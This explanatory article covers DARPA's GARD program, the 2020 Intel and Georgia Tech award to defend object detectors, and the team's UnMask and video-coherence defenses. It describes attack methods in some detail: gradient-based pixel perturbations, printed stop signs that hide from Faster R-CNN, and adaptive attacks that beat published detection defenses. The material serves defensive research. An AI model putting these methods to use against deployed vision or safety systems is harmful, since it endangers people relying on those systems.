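# The 2020 DARPA award to Intel and Georgia Tech for defenses against adversarial attacks on machine learning

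## Attacks on image recognition and DARPA's call for defenses, 2018–2019

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, ran a four-year research program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to protect machine-learning systems from inputs made to fool them. In April 2020, Georgia Tech announced that it and Intel would lead one of the program's teams, which would work on protecting object detectors, models that label each object in an image or video and draw a bounding box around it. Two years earlier, Polo Chau, who led Georgia Tech's side of the team, had shown with colleagues there and at Intel that a printed stop sign could fool such a detector.

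### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported them in deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition. The networks mislabeled altered pictures that looked the same as the originals to a person.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a way to make adversarial examples that takes little computation. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the right one. An attacker can use calculus to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then change every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. An ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough to change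 the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They attributed this to the large number of pixels in an image. Suppose a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. If every input changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*. The total change therefore grows with *n* even though each input still changes by only ε.

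The perturbation bound, ε, is the most by which an attacker may change any one pixel. Researchers usually give it as a number out of 255, because an 8-bit image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker may change every pixel in the image, as long as each change stays within ε. A sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels but changes them by far more than ε, so a guarantee stated in terms of ε does not cover it.

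An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the common division into three types: a white-box attacker knows the model and its defense in full, a gray-box attacker knows only the model, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Black-box attacks can still work, since an image that fools one network often fools others. Good gray-box results are weaker evidence than they may look, because they don't show how well the defense would work against someone who learns of it and designs an adaptive attack to beat it.

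### Adversarial training and its two weaknesses

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of defenses and broken most of the prominent ones. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly, was among the few that still held up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

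$$\min_{\theta}\ \ \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\ \ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and the average is taken over all such pairs the model might be given. The model's adjustable parameters are θ, and *L* is the loss. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the image, choosing it from the allowed set 𝒮, which might contain every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. The outer minimum is over the parameters, which the trainer chooses to make the average of that loss as small as possible.

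Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point near the image, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into 𝒮 if it has left, and repeats. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an ε of 8 out of 255. The trained network correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) later reported that an ordinary network scored 95.0% on unaltered images and 0% under the same kind of attack.

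In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for proposals that opened the program, DARPA described this approach as promising and principled but said it was slow to train and protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way.

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack within each training step. With a *K*-step attack, each training step needs roughly *K* + 1 times the computation of an ordinary one. Shafahi and colleagues put the overall slowdown at 3 to 30 times. On CIFAR-10, their seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. They noted that one group had used 128 high-end graphics processors to apply the method to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Their own faster method reuses the gradient computed for updating the model to update the perturbation as well, and trains on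 each batch of images several times in a row. It took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10 and matched the robustness of the slow method. DARPA's complaint about speed was therefore already weaker two months after the agency made it, although *Fast is better than free* (2020) still reported that training a robust ImageNet classifier with the faster method took two days, compared with hours for an ordinary one.

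The other fault was harder to repair. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied models that must withstand several kinds of change, such as small changes to every pixel, a limited total change concentrated on a few pixels, or a slight rotation. They proved that in a simplified two-class problem, resisting one kind can rule out resisting another, so that no classifier does better than random guessing when its accuracy is averaged over both. They cautioned that real data are more complicated, but their experiments also showed a trade-off. Training a model against several kinds at once usually added 5 to 10% to its error, compared with a model trained and tested on a single kind. An MNIST network trained against three kinds kept only about 50% accuracy.

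Researchers still use adversarial training despite both complaints. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD, plus others from a public ranking that scores models at ε = 4/255.

### ShapeShifter

All of this work concerned classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Shang-Tse Chen, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, explained in Georgia Tech's *Erasing Stop Signs* (2018) that a classifier shown a park outputs "park", while a detector labels the trees, people and benches and draws a box around each. A driving system needs a detector because road signs fill only part of a camera's image.

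Two 2017 papers gave decent reasons to think that altered objects would not fool object detectors. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed altered stop signs and photographed them. Of the images from one iterative attack that had fooled the detector YOLO on the computer, 32% failed when photographed from half a meter and 86% failed from a meter and a half. The test at the longer distance was not very sensitive, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, the same group ran two standard detectors on physical signs that another team had used to fool classifiers. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group thought this was because a detector never places its box around an object exactly, so the pattern reaches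 the labeling stage shifted and rescaled in ways the attacker cannot foresee. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown that such signs could fool detectors, not that detectors were immune.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) showed otherwise in *ShapeShifter*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes many regions that might hold an object and then labels each one. A sign falls inside several overlapping regions, so an attack has to make the detector mislabel all of them. The team had white-box access to the model and treated the attack as an optimization problem. In each round, a program pasted the sign onto varied backgrounds at random positions, sizes and rotations, then adjusted its colors to make the wrong label more likely on average across all the regions. Averaging over distortions was an existing technique for attacking classifiers, and here it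 dealt with the shifting and rescaling that were the basis of Lu and colleagues' doubts. The program could change only the red part of the sign, so a person could still read the white lettering.

The team printed three main signs: one designed to be recognized as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything other than a stop sign. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle. They also drove toward each sign in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a phone filming from the windshield and a real stop sign next to the fake one.

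| Intended label | Indoor photos with that label | Indoor photos not read as a stop sign | Drive-by frames | Read as a stop sign | Given another label | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything else | n/a | 11 of 15 | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame, but in most frames it did not detect the fake one at all, which is dangerous for a stop sign. The frames came from a single recording of each sign, so they amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

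The signs were also conspicuous. The detector gave fainter versions the intended label in only 13% (person) and 27% (sports ball) of the indoor photos. The attack also did not carry over reliably to detectors it had not been built for. Six of seven other models found a stop sign in all 15 photos of the "anything else" version, although a few did miss the "person" version. Chen and colleagues conceded that real safety systems probably do not run an off-the-shelf detector trained on everyday objects. In the university's news story, Chen said that ShapeShifter had succeeded in attacking self-driving cars, but the experiment tested a detector on recorded video and involved no self-driving car.

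A separate team reported a similar result in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Its altered posters made YOLO miss a stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and posters built against YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames. The team also made stickers that caused a detector to report stop signs where none existed. Attacks that work without access to the model remained rare, however. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) counts only three earlier works that hid a physical sign from a model the attacker could not inspect.

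ShapeShifter predates GARD and credits National Science Foundation grants and a gift from Intel. Chen and colleagues cite earlier attacks on object detectors through digital images, and they added a targeted attack that still worked when printed and filmed from a moving car. Georgia Tech therefore overstated the project's novelty in 2020 when it described it as the first to identify security vulnerabilities in object detectors.

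### DARPA's solicitation

DARPA first gave notice of GARD in late January 2019, which Nextgov covered in *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019). The agency met prospective bidders on February 6. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published that day, program manager Hava Siegelmann said the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The announcement gave the example of a self-driving car's software that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. This appears to be the classifier attack whose signs, Lu and colleagues had found, did not fool detectors.

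The full solicitation followed on February 12, with proposals due by April 11. DARPA set three objectives: a theoretical foundation for defensible AI, general defense algorithms built on sound principles, and a way of evaluating defenses in realistic scenarios. It wanted defenses against whole classes of threat and excluded work aimed solely at particular attacks. The solicitation covered poisoned training data as well as altered inputs, physical objects as well as digital images, and attackers with anything from full knowledge of the system to almost none. DARPA called attackers "black box" if they could only send the system queries and see the answers, and "blind" if they could not do even that. Bidders on defenses had to work on still images and on either audio or video. DARPA accepted attack detection as a component of a defense but excluded methods that did nothing else. That exclusion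 is directly relevant to the idea Intel and Georgia Tech would propose, which was to flag detections that make no sense.

The program had two technical areas. TA1 covered defense research, with one branch for theory and one for working defenses. DARPA called the second branch the heart of the program. TA2 covered evaluation, including a shared testbed. DARPA expected to make several TA1 awards and a single TA2 award. No organization selected for TA1 could hold any part of TA2, so that none would judge its own defense. TA1 teams were to test against published attacks rather than invent new ones.

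GARD was to last 48 months, and the tests would get harder in each of its three phases:

- **Phase 1 (12 months):** data from a single sensor, such as one camera. Tasks included classifying, detecting and locating objects, on datasets the size of ImageNet or larger.
- **Phase 2 (18 months):** several cameras or microphones at once, prediction tasks, black-box attacks, combined attacks, and backdoors planted through poisoned data.
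- **Phase 3 (18 months):** mixed sensors such as audio with video, defenses that adapt or gather their own data, and white-box attacks.

Each phase would include at least one evaluation in the physical world. DARPA scheduled reviews about every six months and required quarterly technical reports and source code from every funded organization. Theory teams also had to produce publishable papers in each phase.

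Two ratios measured success. Going by DARPA's descriptions of them, *N* is a model's accuracy with no attack, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defense, *B* its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense wins back, and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

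$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DARPA suggested Mądry's adversarial training as a baseline and set these targets:

| Phase | DFOM, every kind of input | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 | above 1.3 | above 1.3 |
| 2 | above 0.7 | above 2 | above 10 |
| 3 | above 0.95 | above 3 | above 100 |

In the CIFAR-10 results from Shafahi and colleagues, *N* is 95.0%, *P* is 0% and *B* is 45.8%. Adversarial training itself therefore has a DFOM of 0.48, already above the Phase 1 target. A perfect defense, with *M* equal to *N*, would have a DIBD of only about 2.1, so no defense could reach the Phase 3 image target of 3 on this dataset. A DIBD above 3 is possible only where the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and one above 100 only where it recovers less than 1%. DARPA may have expected baselines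 to do that badly on video and sound, where hardly anyone had worked on defenses. When judging results, it would weigh the targets against the computing required, energy use and the difficulty of each scenario.

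## The award announced in April 2020

On April 9, 2020, Intel announced that DARPA had chosen it and Georgia Tech to lead a GARD team, in what it called a "four-year, multimillion-dollar joint effort". Intel was the prime contractor, which signs the contract with the government and passes part of the money on to its partners. Jason Martin, a principal engineer at Intel Labs, the company's research division, was Intel's principal investigator. Polo Chau, an associate professor of computational science and engineering, led the work at Georgia Tech. Both had co-written the ShapeShifter paper. In the first phase, the team planned to make object detectors harder to fool by checking whether detections were coherent in space, over time and in meaning.

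Neither partner presented the threat as urgent. Georgia Tech wrote that there were no known real-world attacks on object detectors, and Intel called adversarial attacks rare. Martin was glad that this gave researchers time. "It's not a 'panic now' sort of scenario," he said, as quoted in Fudzilla's *Intel involved in AI defence programme*.

The announcement gave few details of what the team had promised. Intel took its statement of GARD's goal almost word for word from DARPA's solicitation, so the statement describes the whole program, of which the team's work on object detectors was one part.

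### One team among several

DARPA ran GARD, and Intel was the prime contractor only for its own team. Some readers thought that Intel and Georgia Tech would run the whole program, an easy mistake given Intel's wording. The body of Intel's announcement says that the two would lead a "program team", but Intel left out the word "team" in the subheading on its website and in the summary attached to the press release. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* reported that the pair was "taking the reins" of the program and would manage it. On April 10 the outlet added a note about DARPA's continuing leadership, but the article still calls Intel "GARD's prime contractor".

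The technology publication Protocol counted 17 participating organizations, according to Fudzilla. Intel and Georgia Tech led the part of the defense work concerned with attacks that alter physical objects.

No complete list of the 17 seems to be public, but several sources name some of them:

- The University of Maryland had a team under Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist. University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award* gives the project's title as "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward". The team wanted defenses that came with a mathematical proof that certain attacks could not get through, as UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* explains. (UMIACS is the university's institute for advanced computer studies.)
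- The University of Southern California had a project called "Learning Robust Representations", and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago had an award of its own.
- Press reports from April 2020 also name IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.
- On its program page, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the agency credits researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the program's shared testbed, software tools, benchmark data and training materials.

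With Intel and Georgia Tech, that makes 14 organizations. Some of those on DARPA's page may have joined after Protocol made its count.

### The money

Georgia Tech said its share of the funding was $1.3 million. Neither partner gave the total or Intel's share, and the solicitation doesn't reveal them because DARPA had not fixed award sizes in advance. Searches by agreement number and by Intel's name found no spending record, but they did not cover USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, so a figure may exist there.

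Records of other GARD awards give some idea of the scale. HigherGov, which republishes federal spending data, has pages for three university awards: HR00112020009 (Southern California), HR00112020003 (the Toyota institute) and HR00112020007 (Maryland).

| University | Start | First commitment | Total committed | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | January 30, 2020 | $880,000 | $4,859,695 | May 16, 2024 |
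| Toyota institute, Chicago | December 6, 2019 | $174,000 | $3,088,765 | February 16, 2024 |
| Maryland | December 12, 2019 | $186,000 | $3,077,884 | May 15, 2024 |

DARPA initially committed only a small part of each total and gave each university a 12-month base period. It extended the agreements and added money as the program went on. In the solicitation, DARPA had reserved the right to pay in installments and to make later phases optional. Georgia Tech's $1.3 million was therefore probably the sum planned for all four years, which the university would receive in full only if DARPA kept the team on.

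If the Intel team's award was about as large as these three, Georgia Tech's share was between a quarter and two-fifths of it. This is a rough estimate, because a company's costs differ from a university's and Intel may have contributed its own money.

The team appears to have started work before the April 2020 announcement. DARPA had told bidders to assume a start date of December 1, 2019, and all three universities had agreements in place by the end of January 2020. Intel and Georgia Tech did not say when their own work began.

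### Contract, grant or "other transaction"

Intel's phrase "prime contractor" suggests a contract, while Georgia Tech called the award a grant. Legally, it was probably neither. The best evidence is in the acknowledgments of the UnMask paper, where Freitas and colleagues credit "a DARPA grant" but then cite "Agreement number HR00112030001 between the Government and the Performer".

The Defense Department assigns these award numbers by a fixed pattern, set out in eCFR's *DoD Grants and Agreements* (2003). The first six characters, HR0011, identify DARPA's contracting office. The next two, 20, give the fiscal year in which the number was assigned, which began in October 2019. The ninth character shows the kind of award: 1 for a grant, 2 for a cooperative agreement, and 3 for any other instrument that is not a procurement contract. The last four are a serial number. The three university awards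 have a 2 as the ninth character and HigherGov lists them as cooperative agreements, so DARPA was following the pattern. The Intel team's number has a 3, the code for an instrument that is not a grant, cooperative agreement or procurement contract.

The award was very likely an other transaction for research, but this is an inference from its number and the wording in the UnMask paper, and no public award record confirms it. The GARD solicitation allowed procurement contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions, and left the choice to DARPA's contracting officer. DARPA's template for an *Other Transaction for Research* uses the number format HR0011-XX-3-XXXX, as does a version for consortia. Its template for an *Other Transaction for Prototypes* has a 9 in place of the 3. The research templates also describe an agreement between the Government and a "Performer" or consortium,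 which is close to the wording in the UnMask paper.

Two later sources refer to a contract, but they don't establish what kind of agreement Intel signed. The code repository in which Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published their GARD defenses credits DARPA "Contract No. HR001119S0026", as does *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). That number links the work to GARD, but it belongs to the 2019 solicitation, which DARPA addressed to every bidder.

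"Other transaction" is the government's name for an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Agencies use procurement contracts to buy goods or services for the government's direct use, while the Defense Department uses other transactions for research to support work that serves a wider public purpose, which suits a program meant to produce published science. An agency can sign procurement contracts on its own inherent authority but needs a statute to make an other transaction award. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs government purchasing, does not apply to these awards unless another rule requires it, so the two sides are freer to negotiate.

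The Defense Department has long used such agreements to bring commercial companies into its research. The Federal Register's *DoD Grant and Agreement Regulations* (2003) describes how the department developed several types for "dual-use" research, which has both commercial and military applications. In 1997 it merged the similar types into a class called technology investment agreements. Some of these are cooperative agreements, and the rest are a kind of other transaction, which also has a 3 in its number. Intel's award may have been a technology investment agreement.

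DARPA's research template shows what the terms can look like:

- DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone, once its representative has checked that the company has reached it.
- The company owns what it invents. The government receives a permanent free license to use the inventions, and it can make the company license them to others if the company does too little to put them to practical use.
- Either side may end the agreement, after consulting the other, on a reasonable finding that the work will not produce useful results.
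- The two sides first try to settle any dispute by discussion. If that fails, either can ask a DARPA executive and a company executive for a joint decision, and if those two cannot agree, DARPA's deputy director can settle the matter.
- The company has to put the patent terms into its agreements with research partners, a position that Georgia Tech would have held under Intel.

Intel's terms may have been different. DARPA wrote this template for awards of $2 million or less to companies that do little traditional defense business, and the version it now publishes dates from after 2020. The patent terms are also similar to those in ordinary federal research contracts, which usually let a company keep its inventions.

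The form of the award also affects who may have paid for the research. DARPA did not require bidders to share costs, but it said it would carefully consider cost sharing where the law behind an award called for it, and gave other transactions for research as an example. Intel may therefore have put some of its own money into the "multimillion-dollar joint effort". HigherGov records no outside money in the three university awards.

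### The earlier center at Georgia Tech

Intel and Georgia Tech had worked together since at least 2017 through the Intel Science and Technology Center for Adversary-Resilient Security Analytics, or ISTC-ARSA. The center belonged to the university's Institute for Information Security and Privacy. Its researchers set out to find weaknesses in machine learning and protect applications such as security analytics, search engines, face and voice recognition, and fraud detection. In a presentation on its university programs, Intel placed its Science and Technology Centers between grants to individual researchers and the very large centers it supports with government agencies and other companies.

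Students and Intel staff met at annual retreats. At the second, in May 2018 at Intel's campus in Portland, Oregon, the students demonstrated MLsploit, a tool for experimenting with attacks on machine learning. In late 2017 and early 2018, the center's researchers also published work on defending image classifiers with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and can remove an attacker's small changes in the process. The code for ShapeShifter came out in April 2018.

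Much of the center's other work was conventional computer security. Barnum, a project by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel Labs, looked for malicious documents by examining a processor's record of the instructions it had run. Others at the center studied how to compress the records made by Intel Processor Trace, a feature of Intel's chips. GARD took up only the part of the center's research that Chau had led with ShapeShifter.

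Intel had a commercial reason to continue that strand. In 2017 it bought Mobileye, which makes vision sensors for cars. In February 2020, two months before the GARD announcement, the security company McAfee showed that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make a Tesla's software read it as 85 mph. Biometric Update noted that the car used a Mobileye sensor. Intel's announcement did not mention Mobileye, but it said the company had "a significant stake in the outcome". Intel values public funding for university research more generally. Gilroy Vandentop, who directs Intel's corporate university research, says on the company's page about government collaborations that such funding provides "a foundation on which companies can build".

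Georgia Tech gained several years of funding for research it had already begun. Chau said his group studied weaknesses to "get into the mindset of the bad guy" and that GARD was an excellent opportunity to do so. The program allowed less of this than his remark suggests, because its rules prohibited inventing new attacks.

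## Checking whether a detection makes sense: the first defenses, 2020–2021

To make a detector mistake a stop sign for a person, an attacker has to change only the label the detector assigns. In the first phase of GARD, the team planned to make this harder by checking the detector's output for spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Georgia Tech said an attack would have to pass all three checks to avoid setting off an alarm. "We want to inject common sense into the AI," Polo Chau said. Intel said the work would cover still images and video.

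Extra checks help against an attacker who does not know about them. If three checks each missed 20% of attacks, independently of one another, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But an attacker who knows the checks can design an image to pass them all, so the misses are no longer independent and this calculation does not apply. The plan therefore depended on how hard it is to pass every check at once.

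### Spatial and temporal coherence

Spatial coherence concerns where objects are relative to one another. Chau's example was a detector that reports people floating in the air and overlapping in odd ways. The 2020 announcements do not explain how the team would implement this check, and the team does not seem to have published a separate paper on spatial coherence.

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) describe SCEME, a system from outside the team that checks whether detected objects fit their context. It gives each region of an image a "context profile", a list of numbers summarizing how the region relates to the other objects, the background and the whole scene. For each kind of object, a small network learns to compress and rebuild normal profiles. If it rebuilds a profile badly, the object is probably out of place, like a speed limit sign at an intersection where a stop sign belongs.

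Temporal coherence concerns changes from one video frame to the next, such as an object that vanishes and then reappears. The team's closest published work is *SkeletonVis* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a demonstration by Georgia Tech and Intel researchers that credits the DARPA award. It covers models that recognize what a person is doing. One network finds 17 body joints in each frame, and a second infers the action from how the joints move. In the demonstration's example, small changes to the pixels made the model misclassify a lunge as exercising with a ball. SkeletonVis plots the average distance the joints move between frames, and the plot spikes in the attacked frames because the left foot seems to jump around.

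A program could use such a spike as an alarm, but Park and colleagues built their tool for people to look at and did not measure how many attacks an alarm would catch. Their example also used the one-step attack from 2014, which did not account for joint movement. A movement check also requires the detector to have reported an object first. ShapeShifter's printed signs mostly made the detector report nothing, which would leave the check with no sudden disappearance to flag.

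Chau's group returned to video with *SkeleVision* (Das, Peng and Chau, 2022), which studied a tracker that is given a person's position in the first frame and has to find the same person in every later one. The researchers also trained the tracker to locate body joints, hoping it would learn features that are harder to disturb. They do not present this as a coherence check, and the paper's link to the award is inferred from who wrote it and from its use of test videos made for GARD's shared testbed.

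The test was demanding because the attacker had full access to the tracker and could redraw a patch in the background of a simulated scene. The scores below are the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, as a percentage of their combined area. The weight is how much the joint-finding task counted in training.

| Attack steps | Tracking only | With joints, weight 0.2 | With joints, weight 1.0 |
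|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 69.45 | 69.59 | 72.08 |
| 10 | 48.25 | 51.88 | 49.50 |
| 100 | 26.57 | 28.16 | 30.62 |
| 200 | 24.72 | 25.19 | 22.12 |
| 1,000 | 20.54 | 21.05 | 18.37 |

The extra training slowed the attack but didn't stop it. At 1,000 steps, the better version was ahead by half a point. The same version gained 1.6 to 7.5 points on 38 real videos, but Das and colleagues stopped those attacks at 200 steps.

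### How UnMask works

UnMask was the team's method for semantic coherence, which asks whether an object has the parts it should have. It protects an image classifier, although the team's stated aim was to protect object detectors. Freitas and colleagues started from the idea that classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter them easily. UnMask leaves the classifier free to use them and checks its answer against parts that a person would recognize:

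1. The classifier labels the image.
2. A second network, the part model, looks for parts such as wheels, wings and legs in the same image.
3. UnMask looks up the parts expected of the predicted class and measures how well they match the parts found.
4. If the match is poor, UnMask flags the image. It then compares the parts found with those of every class and substitutes the label of the best match.

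DARPA had excluded methods that only detect attacks, so the relabeling in the last step mattered.

The measure of similarity is the Jaccard score, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number of different parts on either. With *F* for the parts found and *E* for the parts expected,

$$s=\frac{|F\cap E|}{|F\cup E|},\qquad\text{and UnMask flags the image when}\quad 1-s\ \ge\ t .$$

The threshold *t* is a setting. A lower one catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. (The paper's prose states this rule backwards, but its pseudocode has it right.)

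Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle "bird". The part model finds wheels, a saddle and a frame, but a bird should have a beak, wings and a tail. The two lists have no parts in common, so *s* = 0 and 1 − *s* = 1, which is enough to flag the image at any threshold. The parts match "bicycle" best, so UnMask restores that label. Freitas and colleagues used this example to explain the method, but their tests included no bicycles or motorbikes, whose part data had handlebars mislabeled as hands.

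Attacks are harder to detect when the two classes are similar. In an invented example, an attack causes a photo of a horse to be classified as a cat. UnMask's list of parts for a cat is head, ear, leg, nose and paw, but the part model finds a head, ear, leg and hoof. The lists share three of six different parts, so *s* = 0.5 and 1 − *s* = 0.5. If the part model finds only a head and an ear in an unaltered photo of a cat in tall grass, the lists share two of five parts, so *s* = 0.4 and 1 − *s* = 0.6. Any threshold low enough to flag the horse also flags the real cat.

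The part model is a Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects as well as drawing boxes around them. Freitas and colleagues trained it on 9,323 images in which people had outlined 180,423 parts, grouped into 44 kinds. Its mean average precision was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so missed parts were fairly common.

### What the tests found

Freitas and colleagues protected two common classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and tested them on photographs from Flickr. They attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD) and a variant with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Each attack came in two forms. One could change each pixel by at most 8 or 16 out of 255. The other limited the total change across the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 300 or 600. The tests used four sets of classes, which differed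 in how many kinds of part the classes shared.

In its headline detection result, UnMask caught 96.75% of attacks and flagged 9.66% of unaltered images. The test used the three classes with the fewest shared parts and the momentum attack with a total limit of 300. Half of the test images were attacks, which makes the false alarms look like less of a problem than they would be in use. If one image in a thousand were an attack, UnMask would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

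The relabeling results varied more. In the best case, UnMask correctly labeled 93% of attacked images, with DenseNet121, the same three classes and PGD at a total limit of 300. The table shows the percentage of images labeled correctly with ResNet50.

| Class set (shared parts) | Unaltered, no defense | Unaltered, UnMask | PGD, total limit 300: adversarial training | PGD, total limit 300: UnMask | Momentum, 16 per pixel: adversarial training | Momentum, 16 per pixel: UnMask |
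|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes (6.89%) | 98 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 0 | 68 |
| 3 classes (50%) | 97 | 92 | 75 | 89 | 0 | 63 |
| 5 classes (23.53%) | 97 | 93 | 79 | 91 | 2 | 63 |
| 5 classes (29.41%) | 97 | 91 | 78 | 88 | 1 | 55 |

UnMask was 31.18 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training, averaged over all the attacks, class sets and networks. UnMask lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 6 points.

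Freitas and colleagues concluded that shared parts matter more than the number of classes, but their results only partly support this. With ResNet50, the last class set did worse than the second under all eight attacks, although its classes have far fewer parts in common. They also suggested choosing classes with little overlap, since confusing a cat with a dog often matters less than confusing a car with a person. Designers cannot always do this, because which objects a system has to tell apart depends on the task.

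The tests were also narrower than the problem the team had set itself. Each photograph showed only one class of object, so a person and a car never appeared together. All the attacks changed pixels slightly across the image, and none used a patch or a printed object. The part data covered 20 classes, which did not include stop signs.

### Attackers who know about the defense

In every test, the attacker knew the classifier but did not know UnMask existed. This makes the comparison with adversarial training unfair. An adversarially trained network has no separate defense, so an attacker who knows the network also knows the defense, while UnMask relied on a second network that the attacker never tried to fool. Freitas and colleagues also trained the networks they compared with UnMask against changes of 4 out of 255, the setting that worked best against most attacks in their trials, and then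 attacked them with changes two and four times as large.

Some of the attacks were also weak. When PGD could change each pixel by at most 8, the undefended ResNet50 kept 17 to 31% accuracy, while the momentum attack with the same limit reduced its accuracy to zero.

Even attacks aimed only at the classifier worsened the part model's performance. In the worst case in the table, UnMask's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. An adaptive attacker would also target the part model, adding a second goal to the optimization so that the model reports a bird's parts. Freitas and colleagues argued that changing all the parts at once is much harder than changing a label, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Mask R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN, the detector that two of UnMask's four authors, Chen and Chau, had fooled with ShapeShifter. An attacker could also choose a target class that shares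 most of its parts with the true one, leaving few parts to change.

The group had good reason to run such a test because one of its own earlier defenses had failed one. SHIELD, from 2018, compressed images as JPEGs and had four networks vote on the label. Cornelius, Das and colleagues attacked it again in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), varying how much the attacker knew. SHIELD labeled 63.3% of unaltered images correctly, 38.1% when the attacker did not know about the defense, and 1.7% when the attacker knew everything. Chen and Chau were among the authors, who hoped that future defenses would face similar adaptive attacks.

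Other researchers were finding the same pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already reported ways around ten detection methods. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses they tested from leading conferences, although the developers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. They wrote that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and advised researchers to put results against such attackers in an appendix. UnMask was not among the thirteen, but two of them used ideas close to the team's.

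One defense for speech recognition transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript, on the assumption that an attack would not work on the shortened recording. Tramèr and colleagues optimized the sound so that both transcripts came out as they wanted. Their attack always succeeded, and the typical distortion needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

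The other defense combined two tests that seemed to conflict. An image had to keep its label when the defense added random noise, which favors images the classifier is sure about. It also had to be easy to alter so that its label changed, which favors images the classifier is less sure about. Tramèr and colleagues made an altered image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then searched between it and the original for an image that passed both tests. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

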